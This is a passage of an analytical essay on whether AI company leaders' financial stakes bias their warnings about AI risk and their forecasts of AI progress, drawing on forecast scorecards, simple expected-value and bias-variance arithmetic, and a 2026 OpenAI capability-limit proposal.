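Hassabis said in 2025 that AI with the full range of human abilities was probably five to ten years away, while Amodei thought something similar could arrive within two or three. Hassabis probably has less to gain from speed, because Alphabet has many other businesses. The man with the smaller known interest therefore gives the slower forecast, which fits the interest hypothesis. But with only two people, differences in temperament or in what their laboratories were working on could easily produce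 the same pattern.

All three men signed the extinction statement in 2023. Their investments were very different, so those can't be the main reason why they agreed.

### Are warnings statements against interest?

A statement against interest is a claim that would cost the speaker money if others acted on it. People usually find such statements more credible, and a chief executive who says his product might kill everyone seems to be making one. Whether he really is depends on three quantities. If the warning brings him a benefit B, such as attention or trust, and has a probability p of leading to restrictions that would cost him C, his expected gain is:

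B − p × C

Suppose, for illustration, that strict licensing would cost a company $1 billion, and that an executive's speech warning about AI risk makes licensing one percentage point more likely. The speech has an expected cost of $10 million. If it also brings in customers or recruits worth $50 million, the company gains $40 million overall. Such a warning is against the speaker's interest only if lawmakers are reasonably likely to act on it, or if it brings the speaker little in return.

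There is a good case that the warnings are sincere. Altman gave his in 2015, when he had no laboratory to promote. Many scientists outside the companies have given the same warning, so the executives didn't need to invent it. Talk of extinction can also hurt the companies by frightening customers and employees and giving governments a reason to intervene. OpenAI said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is the company's own description, without a figure, but stopping work on a model is a bigger sacrifice than writing about danger.

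There is also a reasonable case that executives' warnings about risk serve their own interests. Saying that a technology could end the world can make it sound valuable to investors and armies. Large companies may find licences easier to obtain than startups do, and the company that asks for rules first often gets to help write them. An executive can also ask for rules in general and then object to each specific one. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency to license models, but by 2025, with a friendlier Congress, his main worry was that regulation would slow development.

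The November 2026 proposal shows why it is hard to choose between these readings. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward the week before. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for an opening proposal that other laboratories would have to help work out, but OpenAI gives up nothing until someone sets a number for the limit.

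The proposal would also do little harm to Altman's energy investments. It would limit how capable a model can be, not how many copies a company can run or how many data centres it can build. Laboratories that stopped at a certain level of ability could still need huge amounts of power to serve more customers. A cap on total computing power would threaten Helion's prospects much more, so if Altman proposed one, he would be speaking against his outside interests.

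Brockman has more to lose from a binding limit because he holds nearly $30 billion of OpenAI shares. He has also been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that lobbies for policies the AI industry likes, according to Fortune (2026). The article was about an earlier OpenAI paper on superintelligence policy, which some critics saw as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI instead called the paper a real improvement and liked its ideas on audits and incident reports, but he also pointed to the lobbying. Brockman's donations are probably a better guide to what he wanted than a policy paper, because they cost him money. He made them before the November proposal, so he may have changed his mind since, and future donations would help show whether he has.

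### Can an interested forecaster be right?

AI executives have forecast the speed of AI progress better than most of their critics. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb was that whatever company leaders predicted for the next six months would happen in six to 18 months.

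The other groups' forecasts were sometimes far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI wouldn't solve anything as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

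Even OpenAI was sometimes too cautious. In November 2025 it expected AI to make small scientific discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones by 2028, according to Business Today's *‘We’ve crossed a major threshold’* (2025). By October 2026, more than a year before 2028, AI had already gone well beyond small discoveries by solving hundreds of mathematical problems.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favorable. By August, it had settled five prominent predictions, and only one had come true. The misses included Amodei's forecast about code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. All three were too early, as one would expect from their financial interests. The two scorecards are compatible, because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a few months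 late as a failure, while Todd asks how late it was. The Ledger also deliberately picks the loudest claims, and five is a tiny sample. Todd has a stake in the result, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, but he lists his own misses.

People can overestimate the pace of AI progress without owning anything that would gain from it. AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, was written largely as a warning. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their measurable forecasts was running at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, and later raised this estimate to 75%. At 75%, something they expected in 12 months would take 16.

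Executives with large financial interests can still forecast well because they see unreleased models and experimental results months before outsiders do. They may also have invested because they understood the technology early, in which case the same knowledge explains both their wealth and their accuracy. And they help make their forecasts come true, since they decide how much their laboratories will spend.

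A standard formula shows how better information can outweigh bias. A forecaster's average squared error is the square of his bias plus the variance of his guesses:

error² = bias² + variance

Suppose an executive's forecasts are on average six months too early, with a scatter (standard deviation) of six months. His typical error is the square root of 36 + 36, or about 8.5 months. An outsider with no bias but a scatter of 24 months has a typical error of 24 months, so the executive is much more accurate despite his bias. A listener who knew the size of that bias could do better still by adding six months to each of his forecasts, much as Todd suggests.

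### Does accuracy about pace carry over to risk?

Executives' good record of predicting the pace of AI progress is a poor reason to trust their predictions about its risks. New models come out every few months and anyone can test them, so an executive who expected too much in spring can correct the forecast by autumn. Executives can't learn to predict a catastrophe this way, because none has happened yet.

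The years without a disaster don't help much either. Suppose one executive thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and another thinks it is 10%. The first estimate implies a 97% chance of getting through three years safely, and the second a 73% chance. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should, after three safe years, give the first estimate only about a 57% chance of being right and the second about 43%.

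Executives also have different incentives when they talk about pace than when they talk about risk. A laboratory that predicts a new ability and fails to deliver it will disappoint its customers within a year or so, which gives its leaders some reason to be careful. A leader who is too relaxed about danger can go on being rewarded for it until something goes badly wrong. If executives are right that progress is fast, that is a reason for more concern about safety, because researchers have less time to find and fix problems.

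Altman's forecasts show how much harder it is to check claims about safety than claims about capabilities. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that systems capable of novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and they did. He also described a path to a good future that began with solving the alignment problem. By this he meant finding a reliable way to make AI systems act on what people really want over the long term. He gave no date for solving it and no test for whether it had been solved.
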